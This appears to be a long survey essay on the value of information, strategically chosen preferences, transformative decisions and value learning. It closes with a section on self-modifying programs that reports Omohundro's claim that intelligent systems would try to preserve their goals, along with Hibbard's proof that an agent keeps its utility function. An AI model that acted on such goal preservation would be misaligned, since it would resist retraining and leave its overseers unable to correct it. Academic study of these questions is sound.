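An insurer may have a similar problem. In an example from *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), an insurer could buy information about whether a client will suffer a loss. It would then offer a policy only to clients who were safe to insure, and those clients would learn from the offer that they were safe. The insurer is therefore unwilling to pay for the information.

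### Public information and insurance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different way that information can do harm, in which everyone learns the same thing at once. Suppose that in a wet year one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of grain and another none, and in a dry year the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with. If they agree in advance to share equally, each is sure of 50 sacks, for a utility of about 7.1. If a forecaster announces the weather before they have agreed, the farmer who will harvest 100 sacks will no longer want to share. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is therefore half of 10 plus half of 0, or 5. Since 25 sacks for certain would also have a utility of 5, each would give up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to prevent the announcement.

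Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the state before they trade. Once the farmers have a binding agreement, however, the forecast can't hurt them, and Hirshleifer thinks it more realistic to assume that people have already made such trades. The result also depends on the forecast having no other use. If it came before sowing and let the farmers choose a suitable crop, the larger harvest might be worth more than the lost insurance.

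A trader can profit from a forecast that nobody else hears. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, every trader owns claims to 200 units of corn if one state occurs and 80 if the other does. A trader who alone learns that the first state will occur can sell his now worthless claims on the second at the old price, buy more claims on the first, and finish with 333 units. If everybody learns it, nobody will buy his claims on the second state, and he finishes with 200. Good's theorem applies to the informed trader because he is too small to move prices and nobody reacts to what he knows. But his gain comes entirely from the other traders, since there is no extra corn.

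*Relational Communication* (2019) relates Hirshleifer's argument to an explanation by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Giving players more information adds conditions that an arrangement must meet for them to keep to it, so fewer arrangements may survive. Before the forecast, sharing has to appeal to each farmer only on average over wet and dry years, but afterwards it has to appeal to her in the kind of year that is coming.

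Public information can also hurt people who are trying to coordinate. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) gives a model in which Ann wants her act to match both the facts and Bob's act, but Bob also wants to match Carol. When Bob and Carol share a signal, Bob may rely on it so heavily to match Carol that his act ends up further from the facts. If this hurts Ann more than her own better information helps her, she is worse off.

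### When more information can't hurt

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, prove for a very general class of such games that more information cannot hurt the player who gets it. The reason is similar to Osborne's remark about ignoring information. A player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. Every strategy she had before is still available after she learns something, so this guarantee can't fall, even if her opponent doesn't believe that she will ignore what she has learned.

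Their result extends Pęski's theorem, the analogue for zero-sum games of Blackwell's theorem for single agents. Suppose the players' signals are independent given the state. Then information arrangement A is at least as good for a player as arrangement B in every zero-sum game exactly when her signal in B is a garbling of her signal in A, and her opponent's signal in A is a garbling of his signal in B.

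Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) point out in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that the exception requires the players to start with the same beliefs. For example, suppose two people are each 90 per cent sure of opposite results in a match, and they can bet 1 against each other at even odds. Each expects to gain 0.8. If someone tells them the result first, one of them will refuse to bet and both will get nothing. Both would therefore rather not be told, because their expected gains add up to 1.6 even though the actual gains and losses from the bet add up to zero.

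Outside zero-sum games, these economists found examples in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell one of these examples. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses the colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player says the opposite of the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen the card, both name its true colour and get $2 each.

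*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gave a condition under which everyone gains from better information. The condition is that, among all the combinations of payoffs the players could achieve with the better information, one is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives any player more. The condition holds for two friends who want only to meet at whichever café is open, and for a single decision-maker, whose payoff can't conflict with anyone else's. It fails in Osborne's game, where the informed column player's best payoff of 3 leaves the row player with 0, while the row player's best outcome gives both players 2.

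The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. If no combination in a set of possible payoffs is best for everyone, some game with those payoffs gives at least one player a reason to prefer poorer information, though other games with the same payoffs may not.

### Do people avoid harmful information?

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, used an auction to test whether bidders can do better by knowing less. Two bidders each submit a secret bid for an object, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. If the object is worth 50 to both and both know this, each has a reason to outbid the other until both bid 50 and neither makes a profit. If each knows only her own value, bidding 50 could never earn her a profit, so both bid less and the winner profits.

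The experimenters recruited 124 people in Berkeley, most of whom stayed for the auction, which had ten rounds with changing partners. The two values in a round were usually close, such as 50 and 49. Average profit was 8.04 when bidders knew only their own values and 5.91 when both values were public. Before playing, participants said which version they preferred and how much it was worth to them, and their answers affected what they earned. Many preferred public values, even though bidders earned less on average in that version. According to the paper's abstract, about half had this preference, but its results list 72 of the 105 participants analysed.

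Jamison and Karlan's explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The participants who most disliked betting on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls were more likely to ask for public values, though the correlation was only 0.23. Those who tended to bid in multiples of five, perhaps to avoid hard thinking, were also more likely to ask. A simpler possibility is that people wanted to know their rival's value and forgot that the rival would also learn theirs. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody could choose to learn the rival's value in secret. The participants also chose before playing any rounds, so the result shows what people expect of information more than what they would choose after experience with it.

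### A bonus for output

Other people can respond to an agent's preferences as well as to her knowledge. Suppose two firms make the same product, and the margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the rival produces r units, a manager who maximizes profit will produce (12 − r)/2 units. When both managers do this, each firm produces 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns a profit of 16.

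Now the owner of one firm pays its manager to maximize profit plus 3 per unit produced. The manager will produce (15 − r)/2, where r is the rival's output. If the rival's manager knows about the bonus, he expects the first firm to produce more, so he produces less.

| | Firm's output | Rival's output | Margin | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
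| Bonus of 3, rival knows | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Bonus of 3, rival doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both pay bonuses of 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The bonus raises profit from 16 to 18 only because the rival cuts its output from 4 units to 3. If the rival doesn't notice the bonus, the earlier proof applies. The best reply to 4 units was already 4 units, so a manager with different aims can only do worse.

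The rival's owner can do the same. If one owner pays a bonus of b, the other's most profitable bonus is (12 − b)/4, so neither wants to change when both pay 2.4. Each firm then earns less than if bonuses didn't exist, but an owner who stopped paying a bonus while the other continued would earn only 10.24.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analysed contracts of this kind. When firms compete by choosing quantities, owners reward output more than profit alone would justify. When firms with slightly different products compete by choosing prices, owners reward it less, because a manager who is less keen to sell charges more, and the rival can then charge more too. Sklivas (1987) found that these contracts make quantity competition resemble perfect competition and price competition resemble collusion. A visible change of preferences can therefore leave both sides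 better or worse off, depending on how each responds to the other.

### Distortions that pay

A small bonus lowers profit only slightly if the rival doesn't notice it, because output stays close to the best level. For example, a bonus of 0.3 lowers profit from 16 to about 15.98. If the rival does notice, profit rises to 16.38. The loss is second-order and the gain is first-order, as with the mildly optimistic investor, although here the gain is in actual profit.

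Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel generalize this in *What to maximize if you must* (2007). They consider distortions that, like the bonus, move a player's preferences away from her real payoffs by a larger or smaller amount. They prove that, with very few exceptions, in any game and for any kind of distortion, the player gains from some amount of it because the others change how they play. They also show that if types with higher actual payoffs spread at the expense of the rest, the population does not converge to people who maximize their payoffs. This contradicts an argument economists had often used to defend the assumption that people maximize their own payoffs, which was that evolution would eliminate those who didn't.

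The theorem doesn't imply that every strange preference is useful. A manager who dislikes output would lose money in the quantity game, and a bonus can be too large. The other players must also be able to respond. When they observe preferences only imperfectly, the paper's weaker conclusion is that payoff maximization *need not* prevail.

In the duopoly, for example, suppose the rival notices a bonus one time in ten and otherwise assumes there isn't one, and the firm's manager knows whether the rival has noticed. A bonus of 3 now loses the firm about 1.8 on average, while a bonus of 0.3 still gains it about 0.02. But if most firms pay a bonus, a rival who can't see it may come to expect it, and then an unseen bonus no longer surprises the rival. If nobody can ever observe anyone's preferences, those preferences can't influence anyone else's response, and a firm that departs from its most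 profitable reply loses money.

### Personas

In theories of the evolution of preferences, each pair of players sees what the other wants and plays accordingly, and natural selection then favours the preferences with the best actual results. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, replace natural selection with learning during a single life. A player has underlying preferences, which measure how well she really does, and a persona, which governs how she plays. The model has two stages:

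1. Each player adopts a persona from a limited set and honestly reveals it. She chooses the one that will serve her underlying preferences best.
2. The players reach an equilibrium of the game that their personas define, and each counts the result by her underlying preferences.

The first stage is an ordinary game, since players choose personas as they would choose any other strategy. One of the paper's examples has the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

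| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Down | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

The column player always gets a higher payoff from Right than from Left. The row player therefore expects Right and plays Up, which gives the column player a payoff of 1. If the column player instead adopts a persona that picks a column at random, the row player's expected payoff is 3 from Up and 4.5 from Down. He then plays Down, and the column player's expected payoff is 5.5.

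In a larger game in the same paper, two players who try to minimize their own payoffs get 4 each, while two who try to maximize them get 1 each. Neither self-destructive player would gain by visibly becoming rational again.

A persona helps only if other players can see it and the player is bound by it. Wolpert and colleagues note that if a player could display one persona and act on another, play would return to the ordinary equilibrium. They suggest that moods and emotions are visible and binding enough, because most people find them hard to fake and slow to discard. They cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. People reject low offers much more often when they must answer quickly, perhaps because they haven't had time to drop a persona that refuses unfair treatment. This evidence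 is weak, because hurried people may just think less carefully about the money. The model assumes that signals are honest, as the evolutionary theories do, and doesn't explain why people have some personas available and not others.

### Does this break the rule?

The rule against choosing a utility function to get a better result permits the owner's bonus, though the bonus looks like a direct violation. An agent may count the effects of a change as her present functions value them, and the owner judges the change by profit, as she would have before it. She prefers the bonus because it yields 18 in profit rather than 16. By the manager's new function, the firm's result scores 36, with 18 from profit and 18 from the bonus, but she gives that number no weight. The example doesn't refute the proof about exchanges, which applied only when a new function affects the outcome solely through the agent's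 own act.

The bonus is therefore best understood as a commitment. An owner who could bind her firm to produce 6 units, and show the rival that she had done so, would also earn 18. She needs a commitment because, once the rival has settled on 3 units, the most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn 20.25. A manager who cared only about profit would produce that amount, and the rival would foresee it. The column player with the random persona is in the same position. If she could bind herself to play Left with a probability slightly above 2/7, the row player would still play Down, and she would get about 5.7 without changing her preferences. In Osborne's game, refusing to learn likewise makes Left believable.

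Preferences can sometimes do more than a commitment to a single act. Suppose the two prisoners deciding whether to confess each get 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, and if only one confesses, he gets 4 and his partner 0. A prisoner who binds himself to silence will get 0, because his partner will confess. But suppose each would visibly feel so guilty about betraying a silent partner that doing so would be worth only 2 to him. Both staying silent is then an equilibrium, though so is both confessing. If one of them visibly lacked the guilt, he would confess, his partner would expect this and confess as well, and both would get 1. The guilt works as a promise to cooperate only with someone who will do the same, but its value still comes from each prisoner's original payoffs. Wolpert and colleagues derive cooperation from concern for others in a similar way, but only for some payoffs,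 and they find that the cooperation becomes more fragile as its benefit increases.

### Are preferences still given?

The commitment reading fits the owner best, since she keeps her interest in profit while someone else acts on the bonus. It fits the evolutionary theories less well, because the payoffs that determine which preferences spread may be numbers of offspring, which the individuals themselves need not care about. Nobody breaks the rule, since nobody chooses the new preferences, but the change isn't justified by anyone's present utility function either. Economists also can no longer cite evolution as a reason to enter actual payoffs in the decision table as a player's utilities.

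Personas also create a problem for measurement. If utilities are whatever an observer can infer from choices, the manager's decisions show a liking for output, and the column player's show indifference. The underlying preferences, which the model uses to judge outcomes, show only in the choice of persona. According to Wolpert and colleagues, adults rarely make that choice consciously. A theorist who thinks preferences are only patterns of choice would have trouble saying which of the two utility functions is the person's own.

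Megiddo (2001), in *Formation of Preferences and Strategical Analysis*, raises the more fundamental objection that some utilities can't be settled before the game has been analysed. Suppose one player could have divided some money equally but instead leaves a second player to choose between nothing for both and a split that gives him only a dollar. The second player may prefer nothing for both, to punish the first. If the first player's only alternative had been nothing for both, the second player would probably take the dollar. His preference between the same amounts of money therefore depends on what the first player turned down.

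Savage's framework can handle this example if we describe the outcomes more fully, as "a dollar after an insult" and "a dollar after a favour". In Megiddo's harder case, the first player chooses between two further games, L and R. If the first player chooses L, the second has to decide whether the choice was generous or selfish, which depends on how R would have gone. But how R would have gone depends on how the second player would have judged the choice of R over L. Neither game can be analysed first, so the theorist cannot write down the utilities before looking for the best strategies. Megiddo proposes looking for utilities and strategies that fit each other, and he allows that a player may not have a unique set of preferences before the analysis.

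This is a good objection to the convention that a utility function is always an input. It applies to most people, since most people care about each other's motives, and describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't remove the circularity. But the objection doesn't give the second player a reason to pick whichever preferences would score highest. If he resents being led into L, he can't make the dollar worth more by deciding to feel grateful, unless he already values gratitude or the first player will treat him better for it.

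## Decisions that change what the decision-maker will want

Under the rule against choosing one's own utility function, an agent judges a change in her preferences by her current preferences. This is hardest to accept when the change is large and she can foresee it, as when someone has a child, enters a religious order or tries an addictive drug. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child and became as boring as he had feared, but he was happy. She asks whether he decided correctly, who is asking, and who can answer on his behalf.

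### Three standards

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would change what she cares about. Her present utility function assigns 3 to parenthood, while the one she would have as a parent assigns it 9. Both assign 6 to remaining childless.

| | Present function | Later function | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as she is | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Have a child | 3 | 9 | 6 |

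If she judges by her present function, she should stay as she is. If she judges by the later one, she should have the child. She could also mix them, giving weight w to the present function and 1 − w to the later one. Parenthood then scores

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w,

so she should have the child if w is below one half and stay as she is if w is above it. With equal weights, the options tie at 6.

Judging options by her present utility keeps a decision-maker from abandoning her values whenever others would be easier to satisfy, but it also makes those values very hard to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) worries that the result would be "a certain sort of parochialism or conservatism".

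Judging a choice by the decision-maker's later utility accounts for the fact that she will live with the result, but she may approve of it later only because the choice changed her. Pettigrew discusses this problem for policies that nudge people towards a decision and count as legitimate if those people approve afterwards. In an example he adapts from Elizabeth Harman, a woman has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She can avoid the risk by waiting three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but her future gladness is a terrible reason to conceive now.

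She would also be glad if she did wait, so her gladness can't settle the question. The same is true in the worked case. If the woman stays as she is, she keeps a utility function that ranks staying higher, and if she has the child, she acquires one that ranks parenthood higher. Other choices lead to regret either way. One of Pettigrew's characters could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards until the novel no longer met them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

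Pettigrew proposes instead that the woman compare how highly she would rate parenthood as a parent with how highly she would rate her present life if she kept it. How she would rate the childless life as a parent doesn't matter. For example, suppose a diner must choose between two menus. The first comes with lemon sorbet and a pill that makes her love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second comes with chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes her hate both desserts, though chocolate slightly less. She should order the first menu because she would love its dessert and hate the other one, even though she would prefer chocolate after either pill.

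### A common scale

The tie at 6 depends on measuring both functions on the same scale. The representation theorems don't provide a common scale, because they don't fix the zero or unit of either function. The woman could double every utility in her later function and subtract 6, or divide every utility by 3 and add 4, without changing the preferences it represents.

| Later function | Staying | Parenthood | Parenthood with equal weights |
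|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Doubled, minus 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Divided by 3, plus 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

As a parent, she would make the same choices on any of these scales, but the scales lead to three different verdicts on her present decision. Judging by her present utility avoids this problem because it uses only one utility function.

A simple remedy is to set each function's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But if the woman's two options were the only outcomes, equal weights would always produce a tie, no matter how strongly she felt about either. Pettigrew adds that a man who kept imagining worse and worse tortures would raise the utility of a lemon ice cream, because each new torture would be set at 0 and the utilities of the other outcomes would rise.

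The economist John Harsanyi suggested that one judge could compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this well enough for a future self whose outlook is very different, so he prefers to compare differences in utility. Suppose the woman's present function gives 0 to losing her job, 3 to parenthood and 6 to staying childless. As a parent, she might judge that her opinion of the childless life hasn't changed, and that parenthood has risen by 6, the amount by which she used to prefer the childless life to losing her job. Her later scores would then be 6 for staying childless and 3 + 6 = 9 for parenthood.

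A parent could perhaps make such judgments from memory, but the woman needs the numbers before she decides, when she can only guess how she would judge.

### Big decisions and transformative experience

Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thinks decisions that transform the decision-maker may need their own theory. She calls deliberately making such a decision "opting", and contrasts it with converting and with drifting, in which someone ends up with a new life through many small steps.

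She uses second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, to understand the man who became a boring father. Before he had a child, he didn't want to have a parent's preferences, but afterwards he had them and approved of having them. According to Pettigrew, such cases show why second-order preferences can't settle the matter in general. If they change along with the ordinary ones, the man still has to choose between two sets of preferences. Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order preferences should always override ordinary ones when they conflict. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel could become consistent by giving up the wish.

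L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). She argues that people can't rationally choose to have a child, or choose not to, by projecting what having one would be like for them. As Villiger explains, Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of transformation. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her something she couldn't have learned without it, and personally if it radically changes her point of view. In the worked case, epistemic transformation would mean that the woman doesn't know the 9, while personal transformation is the reason the table needs two functions.

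The usual reply to the epistemic problem is that the woman can treat her later utility as uncertain. If she thinks she is equally likely to rate parenthood at 15 or at 3, its expected later score is 9. Paul objects that data about large groups don't show how a particular person will respond, and that someone who relied on them would be deciding about her own life from other people's reports. Paul suggests choosing instead according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. But expected utility requires only credences about later utilities, and the woman can have those without knowing how parenthood feels. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, goes further and denies that Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's cases, in which an event that follows from the choice transforms the person, raise any difficulty for the standard theory. That seems right about the woman's ignorance of her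 later utilities, but less so about the conflict between those utilities and her present ones. Even if she knew that she would rate parenthood at 9, she would still have to decide how much that rating should count now.

People also tend to overestimate how much a change will affect their later utility. People considering a move to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than other Americans. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, offer an evolutionary explanation. Brains can produce only a limited range of pleasure, and people make mistakes when two options feel nearly the same. Natural selection therefore favours feelings that adjust to a person's circumstances, so that the differences she is likely to face remain noticeable. But foreseeing the adjustment would distort her earlier choices, so selection also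 favours people who don't foresee it. If this model is correct, later contentment is a poor measure of what a move was worth, because its scale shifts after the move.

### Addiction and consistent planning

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time, so that they no longer want to carry out their earlier plans. He was mainly concerned with how people discount the future, but his approach also applies to addiction. Suppose someone at a party could try a drug.

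| | Present function | Function after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 6 | – |
| Try once, then stop | 8 | 4 |
| Try, then continue | 2 | 7 |

Her favourite plan is to try the drug once and stop, but once she has tried it she will prefer to continue. If she ignores this, she will become a regular user, an outcome she now rates at 2. Strotz recommended consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. The only plans she will follow are never trying the drug and becoming a regular user, and she now prefers the first, so she should refuse. She could do better by binding herself in advance, as Ulysses did. If a friend could reliably stop her after one dose, the arrangement would be worth up to 2 to her.

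In consistent planning, a person predicts their later preferences but judges every plan by their present ones. That is sensible for this drug, but Strotz's method includes no argument that present preferences should take priority. A young bigot could equally use it to restrict the choices of the more tolerant person he expects to become.

George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite approach in 1977 and tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without any change in tastes. On their account, a person who comes to love music has always wanted the same enjoyment, and after years of listening he gets more of it from an hour of music. Pettigrew finds this idea convincing in small cases. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, because he wants a pleasant taste on both days. Pettigrew's brother refused to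 learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he too wanted a pleasant taste all along.

It is much harder to say what stays constant when someone's ideals change. Pettigrew considers the view that people always want to get whatever they prefer at the time. He objects that this would oblige them to adopt any new values, however alien, that their lives would satisfy better. It would also imply that a would-be novelist shouldn't start if she would stop caring about having finished a novel once she finished it, yet it isn't irrational to work towards something one values. Stigler and Becker wanted to explain behaviour, and a constant utility function may do that well. But if people used the constant wish to get what they prefer as a guide to choice, they would again have reason to take the pill that makes a person rate everything at 100.

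### Weighing one's selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She uses her present credences as the probabilities, and the utility of each state is a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in that state assign to it. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she values at 5 now and would still value at 5 later, or a police officer, which she values at 3 now but would value at 10 once the job had changed her values. If she gives her past selves no weight, she should join the police when her present self has a weight below 5/7.

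The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts them. He suggests it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values. This also helps limit the influence of extreme later utility functions. If the woman would rate parenthood at 100 instead of 9, she should have the child unless her later self's weight is below 3/97, or about 3 per cent. Pettigrew holds that a more extreme self gets less weight, and that this offsets its more extreme utilities. It does so only if the weight falls quickly enough, which the averaging formula does not guarantee.

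Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman illustrates the question of weights. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes it from *Reasons and Persons*. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent, and she refuses.

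The nobleman's signature limits what he can do later but, unlike the prospective parent's choice, doesn't affect what he will want. His ideals will fade or survive whether or not he signs. He should sign according to his present utility function, but not according to his later one. In effect, he asks his wife to give no weight to what his later self wants.

Parfit thinks she is right to refuse. He holds that personal identity consists in psychological connections that vary in strength. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already argued that weak connections make past commitments less binding, since a later self may count as distinct from the one who made them. Beck replies that this undermines the nobleman's plan as well. If one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man can't commit his later self to giving up an inheritance. The wife will also have changed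 over twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her own promise. A legal document could still transfer the land without anyone's promise. But the more the young man insists that the later owner is a different person, the more he needs to justify giving away that person's property.

In Pettigrew's modern version of the nobleman's case, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew concludes that he should commit the money, because his retired self's values are distant and deserve less weight. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example. Fernanda wants to spend the money on portraits now but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should commit it to portraits. Burri thinks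 Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it also allows the opposite, so Burri concludes that it gives limited practical guidance. Her objection suggests that many people approve of the nobleman's document because they approve of giving land to peasants, not because present preferences have special authority.

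### Finding out what one wants

Some apparent changes of values are discoveries. The woman might not know how much she would value parenthood by the standards she already has, and spending time with children might help her find out. A rough test can distinguish the two. In the original case, she is certain that her rating will rise from 3 to 9. If she regarded the rise as a discovery, she should already rate parenthood at 9, by the same reasoning that Condition M applies to credences. She rates it at 3, so by her own standards she expects a change of values rather than a discovery.

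Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot gave a formal account of discovery in the 1970s. In their account, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes it, the agent's values depend on an unknown parameter, which she learns about by Bayesian updating. Suppose parenthood is worth 9 to the woman if it suits her and 1 if it doesn't, and her credence that it suits her is 0.25. Its expected utility is 0.25 · 9 + 0.75 · 1 = 3, the same as her present rating in the original case. But if she could find out for nothing whether parenthood suited her, she would have the child only if it did, for an expected utility of 0.25 · 9 + 0.75 · 6 = 6.75. The information would be worth 6.75 − 6 = 0.75.

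Weaker evidence works the same way. Suppose a weekend looking after a friend's children goes well with probability 0.8 if parenthood suits her and 0.2 if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Credence that parenthood suits her | Expected utility of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| One good weekend | 0.57 | 5.6 |
| Two good weekends | 0.84 | 7.7 |

One weekend is worth nothing to her, since she would stay as she is even if it went well. Two independent weekends are worth about 0.33, because there is a 19 per cent chance that both will go well and change her decision. Good's theorem applies here, with the parameter treated as part of the state. Her utility function doesn't change, since it already assigns a number to parenthood for each value of the parameter.

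The model requires that the weekends inform her without changing her preferences. If looking after children made her fonder of them, the trial would partly create the preference it was supposed to measure. Paul would also doubt that a friend's children can teach the woman what having her own is like. The woman must also be able to list the possible values of the parameter in advance, which she can't do for considerations that haven't yet occurred to her.

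### Refining one's values

Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni try to cover such considerations in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They use a version of Jeffrey's framework in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, so an agent can always divide an act into more specific ones. Suppose the woman has treated staying as she is as a single option worth 6. On reflection, she might divide it into staying in the city and moving to the coast. She can't say beforehand what distinctions she will find, but London and Mohseni assume that she has credences about how much they will matter.

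To refine an act A is to replace it with two more specific acts, whose utilities will turn out to be u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability, after refinement, that doing A would mean doing the first of them. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

1. Her present utility for A equals her expectation of q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
2. She thinks it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
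3. She will give both versions of A some probability.
4. Reflection costs nothing.

If A is the best act she now knows of, refining it and then choosing has strictly higher expected utility than choosing now. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. By the first assumption, the average is expected to equal A's present utility.

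For example, the woman might think it equally likely that the city and the coast will both be worth 6, or that one will be worth 8 and the other 4, with q at one half. The average is 6 in each case, but she can choose the better version, so reflection has an expected utility of ½ · 6 + ½ · 8 = 7. If reflecting lowers her utility and she expects each further refinement to bring less than the last, she should continue as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss.

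Unlike Good's theorem, this one guarantees a positive value, because refinement adds to the list of acts, which Good kept fixed. The woman must therefore be able to choose between the versions she distinguishes. If she divided parenthood into having an easy child and having a difficult one, she might learn a good deal about her values, but she couldn't choose which kind of child to have.

London and Mohseni's argument also depends heavily on the reflection principle, which excludes anyone who expects reflection to push her values in a known direction. That includes the woman in the original case, whose rating of parenthood will certainly rise. They accept this limit, and say that they are modelling how an agent makes her existing commitments more precise, not the transformations that Ullmann-Margalit, Paul and Pettigrew discuss. Their conclusion that a rational agent should "refine, then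 maximize" is therefore good advice for someone with unclear values, but it doesn't help someone who must choose between two clear sets of values.

They also apply refinement to conflicts between values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find a way of telling the truth that is better on both counts than anything she had considered, and then she wouldn't need to decide how much each value matters. They prove that reflection has some probability of revealing such an act if she already gives that possibility some probability. That assumption is very close to the conclusion, so the result is useful mainly as a reminder to look for such acts and gives little reason to expect them.

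### Refinement in games

Better information can hurt a player when others respond to it, but London and Mohseni argue that refinement brings gains even in conflicts. They begin with a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has two acts, and let one player refine an act by dividing it into two versions. The new payoffs differ from the old ones by amounts that average zero for each player. Sometimes both players prefer the same version, and the other drops out of play. Because the players keep the changes that suit them both, their combined payoff in the best equilibrium is positive on average, whereas before it was zero.

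The result holds only if refining the game can make it no longer zero-sum, so it doesn't apply to chess or poker. The players must also have the same beliefs about what refinement might reveal. The theorem as stated requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed, but the proof relies on the stronger assumption that they don't tend to be opposed at all. The gain is in the players' combined payoff, so the player who reflects isn't guaranteed to benefit. The result is therefore weaker than a version of Good's theorem for games would be.

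In London and Mohseni's bargaining example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and think they must either divide it or fight over it. When they talk, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each cares only about one part, each can get all of that part instead of half. London and Mohseni prove a general result for the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If the parties start from symmetric positions and might turn out to care about different parts, each expects to do better after refinement.

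The proof assumes that neither party's payoff under this solution can fall when more agreements become possible, which isn't true of bargaining problems in general. But if the parties' prospects are fully symmetric, the result about average payoffs holds without that assumption. Starting from equal gains, the product of the gains can rise only if their sum rises too, and by symmetry each party expects half of the sum. One party may still do worse in a particular case, for instance if the conversation reveals that the other has less to lose by walking away.

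## Machines that can alter their own goals or evidence

A computer program that could edit its own code might be able to give itself any later utility function, which someone deciding whether to become a parent can't do. A program that learned its goal by asking people might be able to influence their answers. Computer scientists have turned the arguments about later utility functions and free information into theorems about such programs, treating a change of goal or evidence as an act the program can choose or refuse.

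### Keeping one's utility function

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it, so a program whose goal is to win at chess has a reason not to turn itself into one without that goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about his Gödel machine, a program design that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes his remark that even a rewrite of the utility function must be "useful according to the present utility function".

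Hibbard's own result concerns an agent that chooses two things at each step, an act and the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that makes both choices for every possible history of acts and observations. The agent scores policies by its present utility function and starts with the best one. Hibbard proves that it will never switch to another, on three assumptions:

1. It discounts the future by the same factor at every step.
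2. Nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.
3. It switches only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some history, switching to a new policy scored higher than keeping the old one. Then the new policy would do better than the old after some next observation. But the old policy already picks the best act and the best successor after every observation, and its options included whatever the new policy would pick. So the new policy can't do better. This is the proof about exchanging functions, repeated at every step.

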